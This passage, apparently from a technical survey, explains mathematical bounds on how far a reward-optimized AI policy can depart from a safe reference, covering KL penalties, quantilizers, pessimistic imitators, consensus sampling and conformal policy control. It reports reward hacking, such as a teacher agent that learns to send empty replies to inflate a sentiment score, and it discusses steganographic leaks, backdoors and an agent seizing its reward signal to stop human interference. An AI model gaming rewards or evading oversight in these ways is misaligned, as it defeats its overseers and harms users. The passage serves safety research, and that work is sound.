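| p | Probability shifted | KL cost, at most | Proxy gain, heavy tail | Proxy gain, light tail |
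| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^−6 | 0.52% | 0.072 nats | 5.2 | 0.072 |
| 10^−12 | 0.13% | 0.036 nats | 1,300 | 0.036 |
| 10^−24 | 0.033% | 0.018 nats | 330 million | 0.018 |

In the middle row, something the reference does once in a trillion tasks happens about once in 760, which makes it 1.3 billion times as likely. Yet the divergence is smaller than the 0.041 nats for the file-management program, which made deletion only five times as likely.

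Kwa and colleagues call a policy "catastrophic Goodhart" if it earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward but has no more true utility than the reference. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.) Such a policy isn't literally a catastrophe, because it is about as good as the reference, but the same mathematics applies to any quantity, including harm. If the reference's harms are heavy-tailed, a policy within any KL budget can have arbitrarily large expected harm. A cap on the likelihood ratio avoids this problem because its bound holds whatever the shape of the tail.

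The theorem proves that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training finds them. With a fixed β and a heavy-tailed reward, Kwa and colleagues expect that the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow without bound. They are more worried about a fixed KL target. In their toy model, a system can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits increase divergence, so the system has to reduce it elsewhere. When the proxy reward is already large, lowering the quality of ordinary answers reduces the reward less than exploiting the error less often. They present this outcome as plausible but don't prove it.

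A bounded reward removes the problem, and the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. But clipping the reward can create a new error. Their example is a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its reward stops falling once losses reach some level, the agent has no reason to avoid a loss ten times larger.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimization is worthwhile. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility grows without limit as β falls to zero, assuming that utility has no upper bound and that the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. They think real reward models violate the independence assumption. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary answers, those within 1 of the average, and scores all other answers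 exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but almost every answer with a very high score is an ordinary one with a large positive error. Stricter selection therefore never raises the average quality of the selected answers above 1.

How heavy-tailed the score's errors are also matters for quantilizers. Selecting only answers whose score passes a threshold is quantilizing, with q equal to the share of the reference's answers that pass. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the selected answers falls back to the reference's average as the threshold rises. In that case, a quantilizer with a very small q could cause up to 1/q times the reference's expected hidden harm, with almost no gain in average utility.

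### Total variation and chi-squared

Because a limit on KL divergence constrains rare events only weakly, developers might prefer a different distance. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. The chi-squared divergence is the new policy's average likelihood ratio relative to the baseline, minus one. The table gives the value of each measure for the quantilizer with q = 0.01, then the highest probability that another policy with the same value could give to an event that is one in a million under the baseline.

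| Measure | Value for the quantilizer | Highest possible probability of the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 100 | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation | 0.99 | 99% |

Total variation does worst because a limit of δ lets the probability of any outcome rise by up to δ, which can be a large increase for a rare harm. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a policy maximizes reward under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself and not a learned copy. In the trading example, market manipulation has the highest expected reward, so a limit of 0.05 moves five percentage points to it from bank deposits, raising its probability from 0.1% to 5.1%. The index fund and the undervalued share gain no probability.

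Cohen and colleagues prefer the KL divergence to total variation because it is infinite if the new policy does something that has zero probability under the reference. Any finite limit on the KL divergence therefore rules out such actions, while a limit on total variation may still allow them. This advantage is narrow because a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. Most dangerous outputs are therefore only very unlikely under the reference, and a limit on the KL divergence is weak protection against them.

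The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so extreme ratios are expensive. For a rare event it gives the bound

a ≤ √(p · (1 + chi-squared))

Making the event 100 times rarer lowers this limit by a factor of 10. In the one-in-a-trillion construction, the KL divergence is at most 0.036 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1.7 million.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize the sum of a chi-squared term and a KL term. For rewards between 0 and R, they show that the largest likelihood ratio of the resulting policy grows roughly like 1 + R/β, whereas a pure KL penalty allows exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, their formula gives a cap of about 8.8, compared with 22,026 for KL alone. This comparison overstates the advantage of adding chi-squared, because the two penalties are not equally strict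 at the same β. The more important difference is how fast the cap grows as β shrinks. Halving β raises it from 8.8 to about 18 under the combined penalty, and from 22,026 to 485 million under the KL penalty.

They also give an example of a reward model that is wrong about a rare answer. In a version with 1,000 comparisons as training data, the reference gives a decent standard answer half the time. Two rare answers, one excellent and one worthless, each have a probability of 0.05%, and the rest of the time the reference gives other worthless answers. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The data then gives no evidence about which of the two is excellent, and the reward model may mistake the worthless one for the excellent one. The table shows the result of that mistake when β is 0.05.

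| Answer | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | KL penalty | Chi-squared and KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 4% | 99% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Rare, worthless | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 96% | 0.5% |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | about 0 | about 0 |

The average true reward is 0.25 for the reference, 0.02 under the KL penalty and 0.50 under the mixed penalty. Raising β to 0.1 would help the KL policy, which would then give the worthless answer only 13% of the time. The mixed-penalty policy is much less sensitive to β and would give that answer 0.3% of the time at the same setting. But if the reward model's estimate had been correct, the KL policy would have given the excellent answer 96% of the time and averaged about 0.98, while the mixed-penalty policy would still have averaged about 0.50.

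Chi-squared suits this problem because it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Developers can measure the root-mean-square error on the reference's answers, because those are the answers people compared. The average error on the new policy's answers is at most that figure times √(1 + chi-squared). For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.05 and chi-squared is 3, the average error is at most 0.1. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough data and a correct model of how people choose, their method never produces a policy much worse than the reference in average true reward. This relative guarantee allows a margin, so it still can't rule out a rare disaster that barely changes the average.

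### Guarantees from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar guarantee from a different assumption. They require the proxy reward and the true reward to have a correlation of c, above zero, over the situations and actions that come up under the reference. If we measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations of that reward, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · chi-squared)) / c

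Suppose the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. With a chi-squared divergence of 1.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.33 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the reference. A developer can compute this bound without knowing the new policy's true reward. If the bound is positive, the new policy is better than the reference on average.

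The weak point is the correlation, which someone has to estimate from a sample of the reference's behaviour. If the reference causes a loss of 10,000 standard deviations once in a million steps, and the proxy doesn't register it, a sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of missing the loss. The correlation might then look like 0.8 when it is really about 0.08, which is low enough to make the guarantee practically useless. As with the quantilizer, the bound depends on good evidence about the reference's rare failures.

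The guarantee also compares how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there, whereas RLHF normally compares only the choices made in each situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly for an agent that acts over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step because the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. Its choices look similar to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost any penalty based only on choices fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

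The experiments give stronger evidence for penalizing differences in situations than for using chi-squared instead of KL. In the diabetes simulation, the reference scored −72.6 on the true reward (in thousands), and training without any penalty scored −599. A KL penalty on choices alone scored −73.4. Penalties on situations and choices together scored −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. In a language-model test, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, with the reference at 16.37. In a pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations gave the best result. These are median scores at the best coefficient for each method, and a developer without the true reward could not directly tell which coefficient was best.

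The distance limit can also apply to the reward function instead of the policy. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) consider every reward function within a set distance of the learned one and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, its shortfall against the best policy for the same reward function. Their objective has no KL penalty. As the allowed distance grows, the solution approaches a uniform choice among all possible answers, most of which are gibberish, whereas increasing β brings a KL-regularized policy back to its reference. The method can therefore protect against reward errors up to a stated size, but the reference's good safety record does not carry over to the new policy.

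## Proofs when the safe reference is learned, consulted or pooled

The bounds for quantilizers and KL penalties hold relative to the distribution that the system samples from or stays close to. For a language model, that distribution usually comes from a network trained to predict what people write, while the reference developers trust is the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues examine this gap in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

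Predictive training keeps KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and a KL penalty keeps KL(new policy ‖ imitator) small. Safety depends on KL(new policy ‖ person), which neither limits. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the person and the new policy can both be close to the imitator but far from each other. Suppose a person calling coin flips always calls tails, an imitator calls heads once in 1,000 times, and the new policy copies the imitator exactly. The first divergence is then tiny and the second is zero, but KL(new policy ‖ person) is infinite because the new policy sometimes calls heads and the person never does.

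| Comparison | KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| Person relative to imitator | 0.001 nats |
| New policy relative to imitator | 0 |
| New policy relative to person | infinite |

The last figure is infinite because the new policy sometimes does what the person never does.

More careful learning doesn't remove the problem, because an imitator rarely has enough evidence to rule an action out. For example, if a Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over how often a person takes an action, and then sees n occasions on which the person doesn't take it, the learner gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2). After a million such demonstrations, that is about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that samples from this imitator could then take the action as often as once in 10,000 tasks, even if the person never would.

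### What happens after an unprecedented event

A million demonstrations only help if they are relevant to the situation at hand. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about situations where they aren't, and it uses an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. The imitator gives every computer program that could be producing the person's actions an initial weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the data.

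Suppose something happens for the first time. According to the theorem, some policy then earns almost the highest possible expected reward for the rest of the system's life, and its total divergence from the imitator is at most the length of a short program. The program must recognise the event, compute the reward, and search for a policy that reaches a chosen reward target.

The proof pairs each program in the imitator's mixture with an altered version that makes the same predictions until the event and predicts the reward-seeking policy afterwards. If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, the altered version starts with at least 2^−1000 times the original's weight. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both programs made the same predictions. When the event happens, at least 2^−1000 of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts the reward-seeking policy. A system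 that adopts this policy incurs a divergence of at most 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, however safe the person is.

Switching uses 693 nats only once, however long the system runs. A system that averages 0.001 nats per token uses more than that over a million tokens, 1,000 nats in total. Even with a budget of only 10 nats for its whole life, the system could switch with a probability of about 1.5%. A cap on the likelihood ratio limits this risk far more tightly. If the cap is 100 for the whole life of the system, the probability of switching is at most 100 × 2^−1000, which is practically zero. But a cap of 100 on each decision compounds, and about 150 decisions could be enough to cancel out the 2^−1000.

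The theorem describes a danger only if getting near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could seize control of its reward signal and keep people from interfering. They think it fairly plausible that only such unsafe strategies can secure near-maximal reward permanently. If so, a system that fully maximizes its reward within the KL budget will choose one of them, because the budget allows it.

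More training data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but it does little to justify a looser KL limit. Switching uses up more of the KL limit as data grows, but only because the simplest events have already happened and a program needs more bits to describe the next new one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data, which is only about 3 after a billion observations. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

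### From Solomonoff induction to trained networks

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and the theorem doesn't cover trained networks. The coin example does apply to them, because it needs no idealization. Language models learn by reducing the divergence of the data source from the model, and they normally give every possible text some probability.

The theorem's argument applies to a neural network only if the network assigns some probability to simple behaviour that its demonstrators never showed, and reinforcement learning finds that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They also trained a language model to play a teacher. The model exploited a simple pattern within a small KL budget, but they say their model and training were too weak to validate the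 theory directly.

They take the theorem seriously anyway because Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded prediction. If the failure occurs even there, making language models better predictors may not prevent it. But the theorem gives no estimate of the risk for current systems. Nobody knows how much probability a given network assigns to a particular harmful pattern after a particular surprise.

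### An imitator that asks for help

The failure happens when an imitator gives an action more probability than the person would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to underestimate the probability of every action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

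Suppose the imitator of a file manager has two equally plausible models of the person.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| Delete | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.09 |

If model A is right, an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which uses the average, deletes folders 5.5 times as often as the person. The pessimistic imitator never deletes more often than the person, whichever model is right.

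Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference for a KL penalty. If the true model is in the plausible set, then for every action

imitator(a) ≤ person(a)

and replacing the imitator's probability with the person's can only reduce the divergence:

KL(new policy ‖ person) ≤ KL(new policy ‖ imitator)

If the new policy meets a KL budget relative to the imitator, it therefore also meets that budget relative to the person. The same holds for a cap on the likelihood ratio, so a policy that takes no action more than λ times as often as the imitator also takes none more than λ times as often as the person. If the person would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no policy with a finite divergence can take it. But the transferred bound is only as strong as the original, so a KL budget still protects only weakly against actions the person rarely takes.

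The true model has to remain in the plausible set. A model is in the set if its weight is at least some threshold fraction of the combined weight of all models at least as likely as it is. To keep the true model in the set forever with 99% probability, the threshold has to be below 1% of that model's initial weight. If the initial weight is one in a million, the threshold has to be below one in 100 million. The imitator then has to consider very unlikely models, and the more models it includes, the more often they disagree and it asks for help.

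Requests become rarer over time. The paper's journal version (2022) describes them as rapidly diminishing, but the underlying theorem states that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, which still permits many requests. For example, a request probability of t^−0.34 at step t is consistent with the theorem. An agent following this schedule would ask almost 14,000 times in the first million steps, and would still be asking at about 0.9% of steps by the end.

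Someone also has to be available to answer, and the system has to be able to wait. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy with a small divergence from the pessimistic imitator, so the system must be allowed to take no action, which a self-driving car on a motorway can't safely do. They also expect the method to limit how far a system can surpass people, since it penalizes radically inhuman behaviour even when it is harmless.

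The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. One option is to train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives an action. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses about the person. Networks with the same architecture and training data may all overestimate the probability of the same action, in which case even the lowest estimate would be too high.

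### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The reference can also be a mentor the agent consults while pursuing its own reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that is uncertain how the world works. The agent considers the most probable world-models that together cover a set fraction of its belief, such as 95%, and follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It lets the mentor choose the action when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than this worst-case result, or when every available policy has a worst-case result of zero.

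They prove that the expected future reward of the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, or comes arbitrarily close to it, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. The guarantee is relative and covers only reward, so if the reward is a poor proxy, the agent may match the mentor's score while doing more damage. It also puts no limit on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that stronger guarantees, which limit how much reward the agent loses while learning, are impossible in general environments because of traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from.

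Their separate safety result shows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to cause an event that has never happened before, even if the designers can't describe the event. The proof uses the same device as the theorem about imitators, but with the opposite effect. It relies on a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No data from before the event can count against this model, so its weight stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it always includes this model in its worst case. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands the decision to the mentor.

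The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent itself is at most

(1 − b) / (c · w)

where b is the fraction of belief that the agent covers, w is the initial weight of the true world-model, and c is the weight of the altered model relative to the true one. If w is 0.01 and c is one in a million, the agent has to cover all but 10^−10 of its belief to keep this probability below 1%. A period of supervised operation can help by raising w before the agent takes over. Even so, the true world has to be among the models considered, and like the pessimistic imitator, the agent is computable in practice only for very simple sets of models.

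The mentor's behaviour also matters, because the protection ends once the event has happened. If a mentor who manages folders deletes an important one by mistake, deleting important folders is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem doesn't limit how often the agent then does it, even if the mentor rarely does. Cohen and Hutter give a harmless example of this divergence. A mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads earns twice the reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer can eventually tell it apart from the mentor.

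### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models so that the result is safe if some s of them are safe, even if nobody knows which. Their motivation is that some harms, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image, provably can't be found by inspecting an output. But a model that hides such messages gives its outputs unusually high probability compared with the other models.

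The algorithm runs for up to R rounds. In each round it does the following:

- It picks one of the k models at random and draws a candidate output y from it.
- It asks all k models how probable y is.
- It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest answers divided by the average of all k answers.

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. The chance that a given round returns y is the chance of drawing y, which is the average over all k models, times the chance of accepting it. The average over all k models cancels out:

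chance of returning y in one round = average of the s lowest probabilities for y

This is no higher than the average over any particular group of s models, including the s safest. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. With R rounds,

risk ≤ R · average risk of the s safest models

This is again the general inequality, with λ = R and δ = 0. Like the quantilizer's bound, it holds for every set of unsafe outputs at once.

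In the following example, three models write a short program, and s is 2. Model C is compromised and usually writes a version with a hidden vulnerability.

| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound version 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Sound version 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Vulnerable version | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.0003% |

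Picking a model at random would return the vulnerable version 30% of the time. Consensus sampling with ten rounds returns it about twice in a million tasks, within the bound of ten in a million. It abstains about once in 1,000 tasks.

Abstention is rare here because the two safe models largely agree. Kalai and colleagues measure this agreement by overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of the two models' probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or 35% for ten rounds.

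For long texts, the overlap can be tiny. Suppose a text involves 500 independent choices between two equally good words, and one safe model picks the first word 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. The overlap is 0.8 for a single choice but below 0.00004 for the whole text. If the compromised model avoids the texts that the safe models write, the algorithm would need more than 37,000 rounds to answer even half the time, and the factor in the risk bound would be just as large. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider the method more natural for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs, such as chemical formulas, than for long free-form text.

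Another experiment tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third encoded a fictitious credit card number in its image. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy case, because the third source put all its probability on its own image, and 30 prompts can't rule out a failure rate of up to 12%. There is also a proof that a single response can leak at most log2(R + 1) bits of a secret. With R = 15, the limit is 4 bits per response, so a 67-bit card number could leak over 17 responses.

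If the models share a flaw, the inequality still holds but offers no protection. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, makes every model comply half the time. The average risk of the safest models is then 50%, so a bound of ten times that limits nothing. The algorithm might accept the harmful answers readily because the models agree on them. Kalai and colleagues note that current models are often vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, whoever trained them. They expect the method to work better against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, because the attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

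To avoid constant abstention, designers want models that give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Training the models on similar data is an obvious way to get them, but it also makes shared flaws more likely. Independent failure is the main reason to believe that at least s of the models will be safe on a given prompt, although the proof doesn't require it.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the algorithm so that it never abstains. If all R rounds fail, the variant shortlists the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance. It then looks at the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave each one and returns the candidate with the largest total. The bound becomes

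risk ≤ R · average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where Z is the chance of acceptance in a single round and ρ is the chance that the fallback choice is unsafe. The proof treats the last term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. This is reasonable when Z is large, but in the example with 500 word choices, ten rounds would almost always fail and the fallback would produce nearly every answer.

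The fallback can greatly increase the risk even when the models agree well. In the example with three programs, it has about a 5% chance of returning the vulnerable version, because model C's 90% is the highest probability any model gives to any version. All ten rounds fail in only about 1 in 1,000 tasks, but the fallback still raises the total risk from 2 in a million to about 47 in a million.

In the reported tests with a minority of unsafe models, 83% of the variant's responses came from safe models, compared with 20% for consensus sampling. That comparison counts abstentions against consensus sampling, which abstained 72% of the time. Consensus sampling returned a response from an unsafe model in only about 8% of cases, compared with about 17% for the variant. The experimenters simulated the unsafe models by altering the output probabilities of safe ones, so these percentages are not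 estimates for real compromised models. The variant is more useful where any answer is better than none, but it gives up part of the safety that abstention provides.

### Conformal policy control

The methods so far require someone to decide how far the new policy may depart from the reference, by choosing q, a KL budget or a number of rounds. A developer usually starts with a target for risk, such as keeping harmful answers below 2%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns such a target, the risk level α, into a limit on the likelihood ratio.

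The method starts with a safe policy and a new policy optimized for performance. For each action, it takes the smaller of two values, the new policy's probability and a cap times the safe policy's probability, and then rescales the results to add up to one. A very low cap gives back the safe policy, and a very high one leaves the new policy unchanged.

The developer chooses the cap using records of what happened when the safe policy acted. If a clipped policy would take an action five times as often as the safe policy, each recorded case of that action counts five times in the estimate of the clipped policy's risk. This works because the developer knows exactly how the two policies differ, even without knowing what effects each action would have.

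Prinster and colleagues start with the lowest cap and raise it until the estimated risk first exceeds α. Choosing the highest cap that looks acceptable would introduce a bias, because it favours caps that by chance look safer in the data than they are. They also add a pretend case with the greatest possible harm and weight, to allow for the next task, whose result is still unknown.

Suppose a file manager's safe policy archives 99% of unfamiliar folders and deletes 1%, while the new policy deletes 20%. In 1,000 recorded tasks, the safe policy deleted ten folders, and two of those deletions destroyed something valuable. The developer sets α at 2%.

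| Cap | Share of folders the clipped policy deletes | Estimated risk, with the pretend case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 5.7 | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 5.9% |

If the search moves in steps of 0.1, it stops at 5.7. Because of the rescaling, the clipped policy then deletes 6.7 times as often as the safe policy, slightly more than the cap. No action is more than 6.7 times as likely as under the safe policy, so by the general argument about likelihood ratios, any harm that nobody recorded can be at most 6.7 times as high. For the recorded harm, the developer gets an absolute limit.

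That limit is close to α but not exactly α. If harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is below one half, the theorem states that

average harm ≤ α + (1 − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if the developer replaced one recorded case with another. In the example, a third harmful deletion among the ten would have lowered the cap from 5.7 to 4.2, so the choice depends heavily on a few cases. For a common harm, a small ε makes little difference. With α at 20% and ε at 1%, the limit is 20.8%. For a rare harm it can dominate. With α at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 0.1%, the limit is about 11 in 10,000.

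Rare harms also require a lot of data. The pretend case alone adds roughly the largest weight divided by the number of recorded cases. For a tolerance of one in a million and a largest weight of 10, that requires about 10 million recorded cases, even if none of them involved harm. With fewer, the method would have to choose a lower cap or return to the safe policy. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice because computing them exactly takes too much computation.

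The proof assumes that the safe policy's own risk is at or below α. Prinster and colleagues regard this as a mild condition, since a developer who knows little can choose a higher α, but a higher α also weakens the guarantee. A policy that causes harm in 5% of tasks can't serve as the safe reference for a 2% limit, however well the developer calibrates the cap.

The tasks also have to keep coming from the same distribution. If the file manager learned its cap on office documents and then moves to a hospital's records, a deletion may be far more likely to destroy something valuable, and the records from the office work no longer give a valid estimate. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur, so some tasks may run under the wrong cap before anyone notices the shift.

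Even when tasks are stable, the guarantee is an average over tasks and over the random choice of calibration data. A file manager with an average risk of 2% could be harmless for 90% of users and cause harm in 20% of tasks for the other 10%. Prinster and colleagues consider an average appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

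## Training experiments on policies held near a reference

The proofs show only what a policy within a given limit could do, so experiments are needed to show what training tends to produce. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold standard" reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They optimized policies against a simpler proxy that agreed closely with the gold model on the reference's answers. As the KL divergence from the reference grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. Cohen and colleagues describe the gold curve as roughly quadratic, so the gold reward falls faster the further the policy moves past the peak.

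Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 when testing their method of minimizing worst-case regret. They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on one reward model and evaluated it with a second, held-out reward model, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of answer pairs. They trained without a KL penalty and only recorded the divergence. The table shows several methods at their peak held-out reward. Rewards are gains over the starting model, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

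| Method | Held-out reward | Training reward | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The last three methods ended up within one nat of each other, but the best gained almost twice as much as the worst. GRPO moved further from the starting model than any of the three and still did better than two of them. So a developer can't find a good divergence in one training set-up and assume it will suit another. Finding the peak also required the held-out reward model, because a developer with only the training reward would have seen steady improvement and had no reason to stop.

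### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested what an agent does with a KL budget fixed in advance. Their reference was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Happy students are a plausible sign of good teaching as long as teachers behave normally, but few people would want a teacher to maximize how happy every reply sounds.

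Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a constant penalty per nat of divergence, but had trouble setting its size. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a network that takes a divergence budget for the whole conversation and sets the share of the remaining budget to use at each token. During the first half of training, they gradually raised the budget from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats.

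The agents learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which the scoring model gave a neutral 0.5. That is a poor score for one exchange, but empty exchanges are short. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and an empty one takes 10. In 250 tokens, the agent can earn at most 5 points from five delighted replies, or 12.5 points from 25 empty ones. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for even more exchanges.

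The agents used most of their budget near the start. Mixtral rarely predicts that a teacher will say nothing, so the first few empty replies added a lot of divergence. After several of them, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so further empty replies added almost none. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to make the change in spacing or to make silence certain, but they used nearly all of it on the same switch to silence and partly succeeded.

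Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a 20-nat budget and four with a 10-nat budget. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore come from three agents per budget and only show what happens when optimization succeeds.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
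| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference against 10-nat agents | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference against 20-nat agents | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between two and five percentage points, but with so few agents, they are a poor guide to how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. A language model's verdict is also weaker evidence than ratings from real students, although a teacher that keeps saying nothing is not hard to judge. The last row suggests that the tighter limit helped somewhat, but even the 10-nat agents were usually worse than the model they started from.

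The budget limits divergence from Mixtral, but the reference people trust is a human teacher. If a policy always behaves in a way that the reference does with probability p, its divergence is at least ln(1/p). A 10-nat budget therefore lets a policy always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just written, "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the 10-nat agents, though within 10 nats of Mixtral, were probably more than 10 nats from human teachers. This conclusion rests on a judgement of plausibility, because they had no set of real lessons in which to count silent teachers.

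The experiment supports most of the argument behind the theorem about learned references. Mixtral gave some probability to silence, a simple behaviour that its human sources would hardly ever show, and reinforcement learning found it. The theorem also relies on reward-maximizing behaviour being simple to describe. The experiment doesn't test this, because silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward.

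### Longer conversations on the same budget

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens instead of 256 with the same total divergence budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agents sent empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often, whereas both should have become more like Mixtral if the average determined their behavior. A 20-nat agent in a 512-token conversation has the same average allowance as a 10-nat agent in a 256-token one, about 0.039 nats per token, but it sent empty replies more often.

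The switch to silence adds to the agent's divergence from the reference only once, so a longer conversation has a lower average divergence per token even though a larger share of the conversation comes after the switch. A developer who sets a per-token allowance therefore has to lower it in proportion to the length of the task to keep the same protection.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

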